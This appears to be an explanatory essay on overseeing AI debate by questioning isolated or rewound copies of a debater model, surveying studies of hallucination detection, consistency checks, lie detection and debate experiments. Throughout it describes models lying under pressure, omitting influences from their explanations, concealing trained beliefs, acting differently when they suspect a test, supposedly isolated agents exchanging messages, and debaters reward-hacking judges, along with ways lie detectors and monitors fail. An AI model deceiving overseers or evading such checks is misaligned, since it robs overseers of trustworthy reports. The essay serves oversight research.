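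Separate human witnesses can also share a mistake. In-Mind's article recounts the case of Kirk Bloodsworth, who was sentenced to death for the 1984 rape and murder of a child after five eyewitnesses testified against him. DNA evidence later cleared him. Human witnesses need a common cause to agree on a mistake like this, such as a misleading photograph or a resemblance to the real culprit, but copies of a model always have one because they share the same weights.

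Vernham and colleagues report that honest pairs interviewed together correct each other, ask each other questions and finish each other's sentences more than lying pairs do. Honest partners remember different parts of the event, and each knows which parts the other is likely to remember. Two copies of an AI debater with the same text have no such gaps to fill, so an overseer could not expect this sign of honesty from them.

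Finally, separating human accomplices makes each worry that the other will cooperate with the police, and one may be more frightened or less loyal. Copies of a model have the same inclinations, so if one conceals a lie, the others probably will too. But if an overseer finds a question that makes one copy admit the lie, it will probably work on the others.

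## Experiments that put the same question to many copies of a model

Suppose a debater gives its usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability p, and the opposite answer otherwise. If an overseer puts the question to k isolated copies, they all give the usual answer with probability pᵏ and all give the opposite answer with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least two copies disagree is therefore 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.9 and k = 10, this is 65%.

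| Chance of the usual answer | Chance that ten copies disagree | Copies needed for a 95% chance of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | 6 |
| 90% | 65% | 29 |
| 98% | 18% | 149 |
| 99.9% | 1% | 2,995 |
| 100% | 0% | No number is enough |

Putting the same question to a handful of copies will expose a debater that answers at random, but no number of copies will expose one that always gives the same answer. The formula doesn't account for whether the usual answer is true.

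The result also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. If a model answers "yes" 90% of the time at a temperature of 1 and the answer is a single word, halving the temperature raises this to 98.8%. Ten copies then fail to agree unanimously only 12% of the time, although the model itself hasn't changed. An overseer who compares two debaters has to question both at the same temperature.

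### False alarms

If an honest debater slips in 2% of its answers, ten copies asked the same question will contradict each other in 18% of sessions. The OpenAI rules let a dishonest opponent quote only the slip. An opponent that asked ten times about each of five terms would find at least one slip 64% of the time. A judge who sees only the quoted contradiction can't tell whether the debater changes its meaning half the time or slipped once in fifty answers.

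The simplest remedy is to show the judge every answer, so that it can distinguish a nine-to-one split from an even one. The overseer can also measure how often honest debaters make mistakes on similar questions with known answers, and compare the disputed answers with that baseline. Suppose the baseline is 2%, and the overseer questions ten copies and flags a debater if at least two answers differ from the rest. It would wrongly flag an honest debater 1.6% of the time, but miss a debater that gives a different answer 10% of the time in 74% of sessions. With 100 copies and a threshold of six differing answers, the false-alarm rate is about the same, and the overseer catches the inconsistent debater 94% of the time.

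The baseline questions need to be about as hard as the disputed one. A debater that slips 2% of the time on average may slip 10% of the time on hard questions and never on easy ones.

### Three early experiments

Researchers first used repeated questioning to catch hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopaedia passages, mostly about people. They labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand and found that 73% contained something false. For each passage, they drew 20 more from isolated copies that saw only the original prompt. Another model, ChatGPT, then checked whether each new passage supported each original sentence, and a sentence with little support counted as suspicious.

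The researchers scored the method by ranking sentences from most to least suspicious and averaging the share of false ones as they moved down the list. The method scored 93%, compared with 73% for a random order. Using the real Wikipedia paragraph instead of the 20 copies gave 94%. A harder test left out passages that were entirely invented and looked only for wholly invented sentences in the rest. On that test, the copies scored 53%, the Wikipedia paragraph 65% and a random order 30%. The copies therefore substituted well for outside evidence when GPT-3 had invented nearly everything, but less well when it had mixed fact with invention.

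Two answers can use different words and mean the same thing, so counting different wordings exaggerates disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, drew ten isolated answers to each question and grouped two answers together if GPT-3.5 judged that each implied the other. If P(c) is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is the sum of −P(c) ln P(c) over all groups. It is 0 when all ten answers agree, 0.33 when one differs from the other nine, and 2.3 when all ten differ.

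For example, when asked what the protein STARD10 does, a Llama 2 model answered in separate runs that it organises the cell's skeleton, that it blocks an enzyme involved in forming reproductive cells, and that it breaks down fats in the liver. The high entropy of these answers correctly indicated that the model was making them up. But the method also wrongly flagged a correct answer about a television service's launch date, because some copies gave the full date and others only the year. A debate opponent could present a difference like this as a contradiction.

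Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five collections of questions. They measured performance with AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, and a version that ignored meaning averaged 0.69.

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) came closer to cross-examination in court. An examiner model questions an examinee model about a claim the examinee has made, then decides whether the claim is true. The same model can play both roles, with different instructions for each. In one example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, the examinee answers Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejects the claim.

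The examination was a continuing conversation, so the examinee could see its claim and its earlier answers each time it replied. The researchers used 1,000 questions from each of four collections. When GPT-3 examined each of its own claims three times and the majority verdict counted, it rejected 71% to 78% of the false ones. When simply asked whether it was sure, it took back only 18% to 23% of them. Between 9% and 15% of examinations ended without a clear verdict, and these counted as rejections, which probably raised the rejection rate for examination.

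About one rejected claim in five was true. Cohen and colleagues read 96 of the examinations and found that the examinee had answered at least one question wrongly in about 45% of the cases where the examiner rejected a true claim. Such false alarms are expected, since the examiners asked six or seven questions on average and each question was another chance for a wrong answer.

A conversation lets the examiner follow up on an answer. When the follow-up questions were left out, the share of false claims that GPT-3 caught fell by about 6 to 7 percentage points. But a conversation also lets the examinee keep its answers consistent with what it said earlier. An overseer could avoid this and still ask follow-up questions by putting each one to a fresh copy of the examinee that has seen only the original claim.

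### How well the methods work now

Newer studies report very different figures for the same methods. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for a small Llama model on trivia and 0.65 for a small Qwen model on medical questions. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.58 for approximations of SelfCheckGPT on a new set of questions. Its own detector, which combines 31 signals including semantic entropy, reached 0.82 in its best run. Researchers often get the best results from their own methods.

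*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 collections of tasks, including summaries, computer code and tool use. How well a detector worked depended on both the task and the model. A method with an AUROC of 0.79 on trivia may therefore do worse in a debate about software, so an overseer would have to test it on software claims with known answers.

Disagreement between copies works as a warning because models often guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing reward a model for guessing when it is unsure, much as an exam rewards a student who never leaves a blank. A model with no information about a protein still produces a fluent description of it, and that description varies by chance from copy to copy. Such errors are common, but a debater can also be wrong without guessing.

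### Errors that every copy repeats

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into variance, which changes from one run to the next, and bias, which stays the same. Asking the same question repeatedly can reveal only the variance. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), where language models stood in for voters, Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. Combining five runs did not represent the worst-served group of voters any better than a single run did, because the errors were the same each time.

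*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines errors that a model repeats. The researchers asked trivia and science questions, took the model's most likely answer, and drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. If all 16 meant the same thing and were wrong, they called the error self-consistent. An error can meet this standard even if the model would sometimes answer differently. If the model had a 98% chance of repeating the wrong answer each time, all 15 extra answers would match 74% of the time.

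The researchers then tested how well semantic entropy distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. Across four models and two collections of questions, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. It could fall below 0.5, the level of random guessing, because copies sometimes disagreed about correct answers, which gave those answers higher semantic entropy than the self-consistent errors. In nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

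An overseer who has the model's weights can also examine its internal calculations, which no court can do with a witness. Tan and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict from these calculations whether an answer was wrong, and the classifiers detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.86. Adding the calculations of a second model raised this to between 0.79 and 0.93. However, different models can share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

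Other studies suggest how common such errors are, though each measures something slightly different. *HACK* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong even though the right answer was in their weights. The models made 9% to 43% of these errors with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. They also gave many correct answers with low certainty. A highly certain model usually repeats its answer, so its copies would agree on such an error. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) had already described these high-certainty errors and found that existing remedies did little to reduce them.

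*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) drew 16 answers to each of 150 questions from three models. The most common answer was wrong about 22% of the time. In 57% of those cases, none of the 16 answers was right, so no method of choosing among them could have found the right one. The copies may still have disagreed, which would have warned an overseer that something was wrong.

Disagreement among copies is a useful warning of error only if their wrong answers differ. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) examined questions where a model's most common answer was wrong. On a typical such question, that answer made up 67% to 75% of all the wrong answers, depending on the model. If the model rarely gave the right answer, most of its copies would have made the same mistake.

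Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and this seems to make their errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without this step, so the weights were identical in both conditions. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times. The table shows how often two of the larger model's wrong answers to the same problem matched.

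| Problems | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics, open answers) | 30% | 49% |
| AIME (mathematics, open answers) | 10% | 19% |
| AMC (mathematics, open answers) | 16% | 59% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, four options) | 61% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects, ten options) | 59% | 77% |

The smaller model showed the same pattern on all five sets. The size of the effect is uncertain, especially for AMC, where the larger model gave at least two wrong answers in both conditions on only seven problems. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14% averaged over both models and all five sets. A judge would therefore see fewer wrong answers from a debater that reasons, but the copies would be less likely to disagree about the ones that remain.

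Althoubi also cites Ding's finding that, on GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the model was wrong 48% of the time. This figure is only a rough guide, because students on a graduate course collected the data without recording the exact model versions, and part of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list of options.

Asking different questions about the same claim doesn't always help, because a model's mistakes can be consistent with each other. In one LM vs LM examination, the claim was that an octahedron has eight corners. When the examiner asked how many corners it has, the examinee again said eight and added that three edges meet at each one. An octahedron has six corners, with four edges at each, but both answers are true of a cube. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given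 at least one other wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a consistent set of false facts.

### Lies and invented details

The models in SelfCheckGPT, LM vs LM and the semantic entropy experiments had no side to defend and no reward for persuading anyone. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not cover systematic deception, but they suggest that the method could become a form of cross-examination for debate by asking about reworded or hypothetical versions of a question.

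One part of LM vs LM came closer to testing lies. The researchers told GPT-3 and ChatGPT to answer questions falsely, then examined the claims. By a majority of three verdicts, GPT-3 rejected 76% to 98% of them and ChatGPT 87% to 99%. But during questioning, the researchers told the examinee only to answer questions about its claim. A dishonest debater also has a reason to protect its claim, and so do its copies if their context still contains the side they must defend.

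Repeated questioning may still expose the invented details of a lie, as it did with Susanna's accusers. If a debater falsely claims that a contract contains a cancellation clause, one copy might place it in section 4 and another in section 9. But if the debater has already named section 4 in text the copies can see, they can all repeat it. The overseer would then have to rewind them to a point before that statement or ask for a detail the debater has not yet given.

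Copies that can talk to each other can agree on such details before they answer, so overseers have to enforce isolation. In August 2026, investigators from METR, which tests AI systems, and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

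## Experiments that change the context of a question

An error that every copy of a model repeats may depend on a detail of the question, so an overseer can look for it by changing that detail. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a short program. Its function randomNum(max, min) picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, the first input, then adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, the results run from 2 to 11. The model Gemma-3-27B misstated this range in 26 of 30 runs, for instance as 2 to 9. The names "max" and "min" had misled it. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which doesn't affect what the program does, the model made the error in only 1 run of 30. Repeating the original question would have produced the same mistake from most copies.

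### What an overseer can alter

| Alteration | Expected result if the debater has a settled view | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Assign the other side | It assesses each step as before | Its assessments depend on its side |
| Remove the reward for winning | It makes the same claims | It was claiming whatever might win |
| Hide the opponent's last move | It explains its words as before | It fitted the explanation to the objection |
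| Negate the question | "Yes" becomes "no", and 80% becomes 20% | It responds to the wording, perhaps by favouring "yes" |
| Reword the question | It gives the same answer | It responds to the wording, or the meaning has changed |
| Change a fact that should matter | It changes its answer | Its answer doesn't rest on that fact |
| Change a fact that should not matter | It gives the same answer | An irrelevant detail influences it |

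Outside training, a model receives no reward while it answers, so removing the reward means deleting the instruction to win or telling the copy that nobody will score its answer. Hiding the opponent's last move means rewinding the debate by one move.

Small edits to a prompt can also change a model's output for no apparent reason. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose heroine changed from Sarah to Anna after such edits. In their test questions, they counted an edit as having an effect only if it moved the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved the rate by 15 points or less.

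### Step 7 from the other side

Suppose a debater argues in ten steps that a warehouse roof can carry solar panels. In step 7, it claims that the roof is steep enough for snow to slide off, so the snow's weight doesn't matter. The overseer starts new copies of the debater and assigns them the opposite answer. It gives them the facts about the building and the text of step 7, but nothing else from the debate, and asks only whether step 7 is correct.

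Suppose 19 of 20 copies on the original side call the step correct, but only 12 of 20 on the other side do. If the side made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so the debater's assessment probably depends on its side. The step may still be correct, because the opposing copies have a reason to find fault with it. The overseer can then ask another 20 copies that have no side. If only 13 of them call the step correct, the judge has good reason to check the slope of the roof.

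A copy's approval of a step gives the judge more information when the step hurts the copy's case than when it helps. Suppose the overseer has tested both kinds of copy on steps with known answers. Defending copies approved 99% of correct steps and 95% of wrong ones, while opposing copies approved 70% of correct steps and 20% of wrong ones. If the judge initially thinks step 7 is equally likely to be right or wrong, approval from a defending copy raises the probability that it is right to 51%, while approval from an opposing copy raises it to 78%. More opposing copies would add less information than the first, since they share its mistakes. An argument would also pass this test if it had a flaw that neither debater could locate.

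### Checks that need no answer key

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed a way to find errors when nobody knows the right answer. They ask a model several questions whose true answers must obey a known rule. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the answers break the rule, at least one is wrong, although the rule doesn't show which.

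They tested two OpenAI models on 380 forecasting questions with four kinds of check. The table shows how often each model broke a rule by more than 0.2, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible violation.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 53% | 11% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 31% | 13% |
| Some forecasts can only move one way over time, such as a sprint record | 42% | 16% |
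| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 69% | 59% |

By Bayes' rule, the chance of A given B, times the chance of B, equals the chance of B given A, times the chance of A. Suppose a model gives A a 40% chance, B a 20% chance, and B a 50% chance if A happens. The chance of both is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the same as the chance of B, so A must be certain if B happens. If the model instead gives A a 60% chance if B happens, at least one of its four answers is wrong. A lying model would need to do this calculation to keep its answers consistent, which may be why the researchers expected complicated checks to remain useful as models improved.

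When the researchers asked exactly the same question four times, chance variation in the answers accounted for less than 20% of the large consistency violations they found with reworded questions.

Passing one check may be weak evidence that a model will pass the others. The researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. This reduced its large negation errors from 11% to 3%, but its rewording errors rose from 13% to 17%. Training a debater to pass the checks an overseer uses most often could likewise leave it inconsistent on other checks.

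In another test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. The researchers then altered the suspects' criminal records. A worse record should make bail less likely, but in 78 cases the model refused bail at first and then granted it when the record became worse.

Which part of the text an overseer edits also matters. The researchers tested a smaller model that predicts whether a legal case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact weighted most heavily in the model's internal calculations flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. In a debate, the opponent might be able to point to such a fact without seeing those calculations.

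Targeted searching is even more useful with strong systems, whose errors are rare. Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any person. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns doesn't change who should win. Yet doing so changed Leela's evaluation by more than an eighth of the full scale in 0.6% of 200,000 random positions. A search that kept modifying the worst positions found up to nine times as many serious errors as random sampling did.

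### Taking away the pressure to lie

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared what models say under pressure with what they say when nothing is at stake. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement. Other copies of the model get neutral questions about the same claim, three direct ones and, for yes-or-no claims, two indirect ones.

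If the model's neutral answers agree and its statement under pressure contradicts them, the researchers count that statement as a lie. If the neutral answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief on the matter. They count evasive statements separately. A model that is wrong in both conditions is mistaken but not lying.

Among ten well-known models available in early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more often right in their neutral answers but lied more under pressure. These models are now old. The automatic scoring matched the researchers' labels only 86% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

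An overseer could use the same procedure on a debater by asking copies about a claim without mentioning a debate. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that presented new evidence for the false claim, because such evidence may change the model's belief as well as its answer. The same precaution would matter here. If the debater's copy has read the opponent's arguments and the neutral copy has not, those arguments could explain a difference between their answers.

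### Influences that explanations leave out

Asking a debater why it gave an answer would be easier than running it again in other contexts. Planted-cue experiments test whether a model's explanations of its answers are complete. Researchers add a cue that points to a wrong answer, then check whether the model switches to that answer and whether its explanation mentions the cue.

Turpin and colleagues used this method in 2023. In one version, the user suggested an answer and asked what the model thought. In another, the prompt included several solved examples whose answer was always A. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention the cues.

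The models in that study wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (Chen et al., 2025) tested two models trained to reason at length before answering, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a cue changed their answers, Claude acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

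Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a cue and then with each of six cues. Five of the cues were added text, and these led models to switch to the wrong answer 10,276 times. The reasoning acknowledged the cue in 70% of these cases, ranging from 40% to 90% across models. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, almost double the figure from Chen and colleagues. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Young's cues were more explicit, the judging criteria were broader, and the model may have been updated. A second scoring method applied to the same answers gave an overall rate of 83%, not 70%.

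Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79% of the time, but they acknowledged a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 36% of the time. Debaters are constantly under this second kind of pressure, since they have to stay consistent with what they have already said.

A judge who sees only a debater's statements, and not its private reasoning, would miss most mentions of the cue. A rough keyword count found the cue mentioned in about 88% of the models' private reasoning but only 29% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

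*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that an explanation can be incomplete without being false, because no short text could list everything that affects a model's answer. Zaman and Srivastava sampled up to 128 explanations per question from three small models. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. Sampling more explanations barely helped when the cue was hidden in the formatting or the question's metadata. An overseer could ask several copies for their reasons, but an irrelevant detail that none of them mentions may still have determined the answer.

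Asking a model afterwards what influenced it is unreliable too. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted thoughts into models' reasoning, such as a wish to leave Einstein out of a list. The models usually left out the name, but when asked why, most seldom mentioned the inserted thought. Qwen3-235B was a partial exception, disclosing the more plausible kind of thought about 71% of the time. An overseer can better test whether a debater's side affected its view of step 7 by changing the side than by asking.

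### Unrelated questions after a suspected lie

Another way to test a statement is to ask about something else. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that puts 48 fixed yes-or-no questions to a model just after it has made a suspicious statement. Some questions were about lying, such as whether it sometimes feels good to lie. Others were simple factual questions or had no right answer, such as asking the model to choose randomly between yes and no. The researchers reset the context after each question, so every answer came from a copy rewound to the moment after the statement. A simple statistical classifier then estimated from the 48 answers whether the statement was a lie.

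The classifier was trained on GPT-3.5, which had been told either to lie or to answer honestly. It distinguished lies from honest answers almost perfectly on new topics, and worked on several other models. For lies that GPT-3.5 told to reach a goal, such as selling an unhealthy breed of dog, its AUROC was 0.76, where guessing scores 0.5. When a model agreed with a wrong answer suggested by the user, the AUROC was 0.42. Using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers raised this to 0.74. When asked directly whether it had just lied, GPT-3.5 never admitted it.

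The classifier seems to detect whether a model is inclined to lie next more than whether it has just lied. It raised a false alarm when the model had been prompted to lie but had not yet answered. It also missed lies when the model was then instructed to be truthful from then on. In a debate, it might therefore flag true statements by a debater instructed to deceive.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested a version of this method on newer models, retraining the classifier for each one so that it did not have to generalise from GPT-3.5. On 31 models told to lie, the method worked better with more capable models. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. The median fell from 0.85 on these instructed lies to 0.50, no better than guessing, on 13 models they had trained to conceal something.

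The scores of two detectors that read a model's internal calculations also fell, from 0.85 to 0.52 and from 0.81 to 0.65. A separate AI model that read the suspects' private reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only training examples in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

So the models' newness doesn't explain the failure. Training doesn't fully explain it either, because the unrelated questions also did little better than chance when the researchers used instructions instead of training to produce one of the same kinds of concealment. The method may work badly when a model hides one particular fact and otherwise behaves normally.

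Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of instructed and trained lies by Kretschmar and colleagues, had already cast doubt on these detectors. According to Cooney and colleagues, both the unrelated questions and the internal detectors performed close to chance in many of its settings. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors did especially badly when nothing in the conversation revealed the lie. But Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that many of the specially trained models used in earlier research were lying at all. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the sentence without forming any belief about the sky.

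To avoid this problem, they checked whether their own models acted on the hidden belief in new situations. One model believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. When it was asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb. Answers to questions like this, which depend on the user's gender without asking about it, reflected the intended gender 78% of the time for the better of the two base models. An overseer could also use such questions on a debater if it had a guess about what the debater was hiding.

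### Deference to the framing

A model may give different answers in two contexts because it follows the role or the wording in each. In Karvonen and colleagues' collection, a model that had been told to output nothing except a tool command invented a file name. Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. It apparently invented the name because the instructions left it no room to mention the problem.

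Assigning a side has a similar effect. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) told three models to play 15 characters with false beliefs. A model would say that the Moon landing was real when answering as an ordinary assistant, but that the government had filmed it on a set when playing a conspiracy theorist. The researchers call the second answer a lie because it contradicts what the model says by default. Cooney and colleagues warn that a model may sincerely adopt a character's belief while playing the role, and then its answer would not be a lie under their definition.

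Detectors that read a model's internal calculations don't reliably track truth. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight of them and found that many responded instead to something that usually accompanies truth, such as obedience to instructions. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct sum appeared in round brackets and the wrong sum, 11, in square ones, so a detector that tracked obedience would prefer the wrong answer. All eight failed at least one of three such tests, but a new detector the researchers built passed all three.

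In the roof example, the overseer could give a defending copy the building's measurements and, without mentioning step 7, ask it to calculate the heaviest load the roof must bear. If the copy includes the weight of snow, its calculation contradicts the claim it is defending. The judge then has a reason to doubt step 7, whether the debater was lying or following its role.

### Recognition of a test

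A model may also change its answer because the altered question looks like a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model might behave well because it suspects that someone is checking, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. In an experiment by Schoen and colleagues (2025), summarised in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly, which suggests that such suspicions affect behaviour.

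The overseer can't rely on the model to mention a suspicion that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified a test 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A model asked afterwards may not have had the suspicion while it was answering, so the larger figures don't show how often suspicion affected behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers could partly distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal calculations of all six models they examined.

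If a debater recognizes that it is being tested, the result could easily look like an effect of its assigned side. Suppose a debater calls step 7 correct 95% of the time, and swapping its side would make no difference by itself. If 45% of the copies suspect a test because the question arrives without a debate, and all of those call the step wrong to be safe, the rate falls to 52%. The overseer would wrongly conclude that the debater's view of step 7 depended on its side.

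A judge scores every answer in a debate, so every question is in that sense a test. The problem arises only if a copy can tell the altered questions from the usual ones. An overseer can make this harder by keeping the format and length of an ordinary debate. It can also ask some copies about step 7 in the same unusual way without swapping their side. If their answers change as much as those of the swapped copies, the swap probably wasn't the cause.

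## Debates between language models and the effect of training

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a debate between language models in which a rewound or isolated copy of a debater was questioned and the judge was shown the answers. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues called their definition of cross-examination "quite natural" for language-model debaters, but they studied it only in theory. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as an open problem whether cross-examination can be restored to prover-estimator debate without bringing back obfuscated arguments.

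Some experiments have come close to letting a judge compare accounts from isolated copies of a debater. In Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, two copies of a model based on Claude 2 argued for different answers to a question about a passage the judge could not read. Each wrote one argument without seeing the other's, because earlier models had trouble engaging with an opponent over several rounds. But the copies defended opposite answers and nobody questioned them, so the judge had only one account from each side.

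Newer training software routinely restarts debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that keeps the opening of a debate, generates several continuations from that point, and trains on all of them. The judge reads each continuation separately, so a debater could claim one thing in one continuation and the opposite in another without the judge knowing. Much of the software needed for cross-examination therefore already exists, but nobody has used it to show a judge how a debater's copies disagree.

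### Debates about hidden passages

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate reading-comprehension questions about stories that only the debaters had read. Software marked quotations that matched the story. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer when the most persuasive models were the debaters.

| Judge | No help | One consultant | Debate |
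|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Weaker model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The model judge scores low with a consultant partly because it accepts the consultant's answer too often. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, it did so about 90% of the time. A judge that always accepted the consultant's answer would score 50% if half the consultants defended wrong answers.

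Khan and colleagues found that questions from a human judge did not help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* similarly found that judges' questions had no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary experiments with Qwen3.5-122B. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) cites Khan and colleagues among the studies in which debates with fixed turns did better than interactive ones. None of these results involves rewound debaters.

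*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extended the comparison to other tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the consultant was assigned the right or wrong answer at random. When the debaters had read a text that the judge had not, debate also beat having the judge answer alone. When everyone had the same information, the results of that comparison were mixed. Some of the benefit in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from debaters quoting the hidden text to the judge, which requires no skill at finding errors.

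### Critics whose claims the judge must check

Elasky and Nakasako first reported mostly negative results. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and judges who saw only the debaters' answers did at least as well as those who read the arguments. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible.

With Goyal, they then got better results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026. A proposer wrote a solution to a programming or visual logic problem, and a critic decided whether to agree with it. Neither could change position afterwards. The two wrote speeches simultaneously in each of two rounds. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

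The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge cannot score well by accepting everything.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | +1.4 |
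| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 29% | +15.7 |

The three large gains were statistically significant, though the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The gains came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. The judge's ability to solve the problems does not predict where the critic helped, since the two logic judges solved the fewest.

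The researchers identify two conditions, both necessary for a gain. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections. In the two pairings with no significant gain, the judges checked much less once a critic was present and summarised its objections as testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later summary that adds a mathematics task, describes the requirement as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

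Both conditions would probably apply to cross-examination. If an opponent quotes a copy of a debater contradicting the original, the judge has to work out whether the two answers really conflict and whether the conflict affects the solution. A judge that only summarises will report that the opponent alleges an inconsistency, without assessing it.

Removing the later speeches made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from a single critique. Rewinding would add little to such a short exchange, but the overseer could still ask several isolated copies of the proposer the same question.

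### Training with a critic

All of these comparisons except Anthropic's measured how well debate informs a judge before training has taught the debaters to exploit the judge. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. If the reward is a judge's approval, the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

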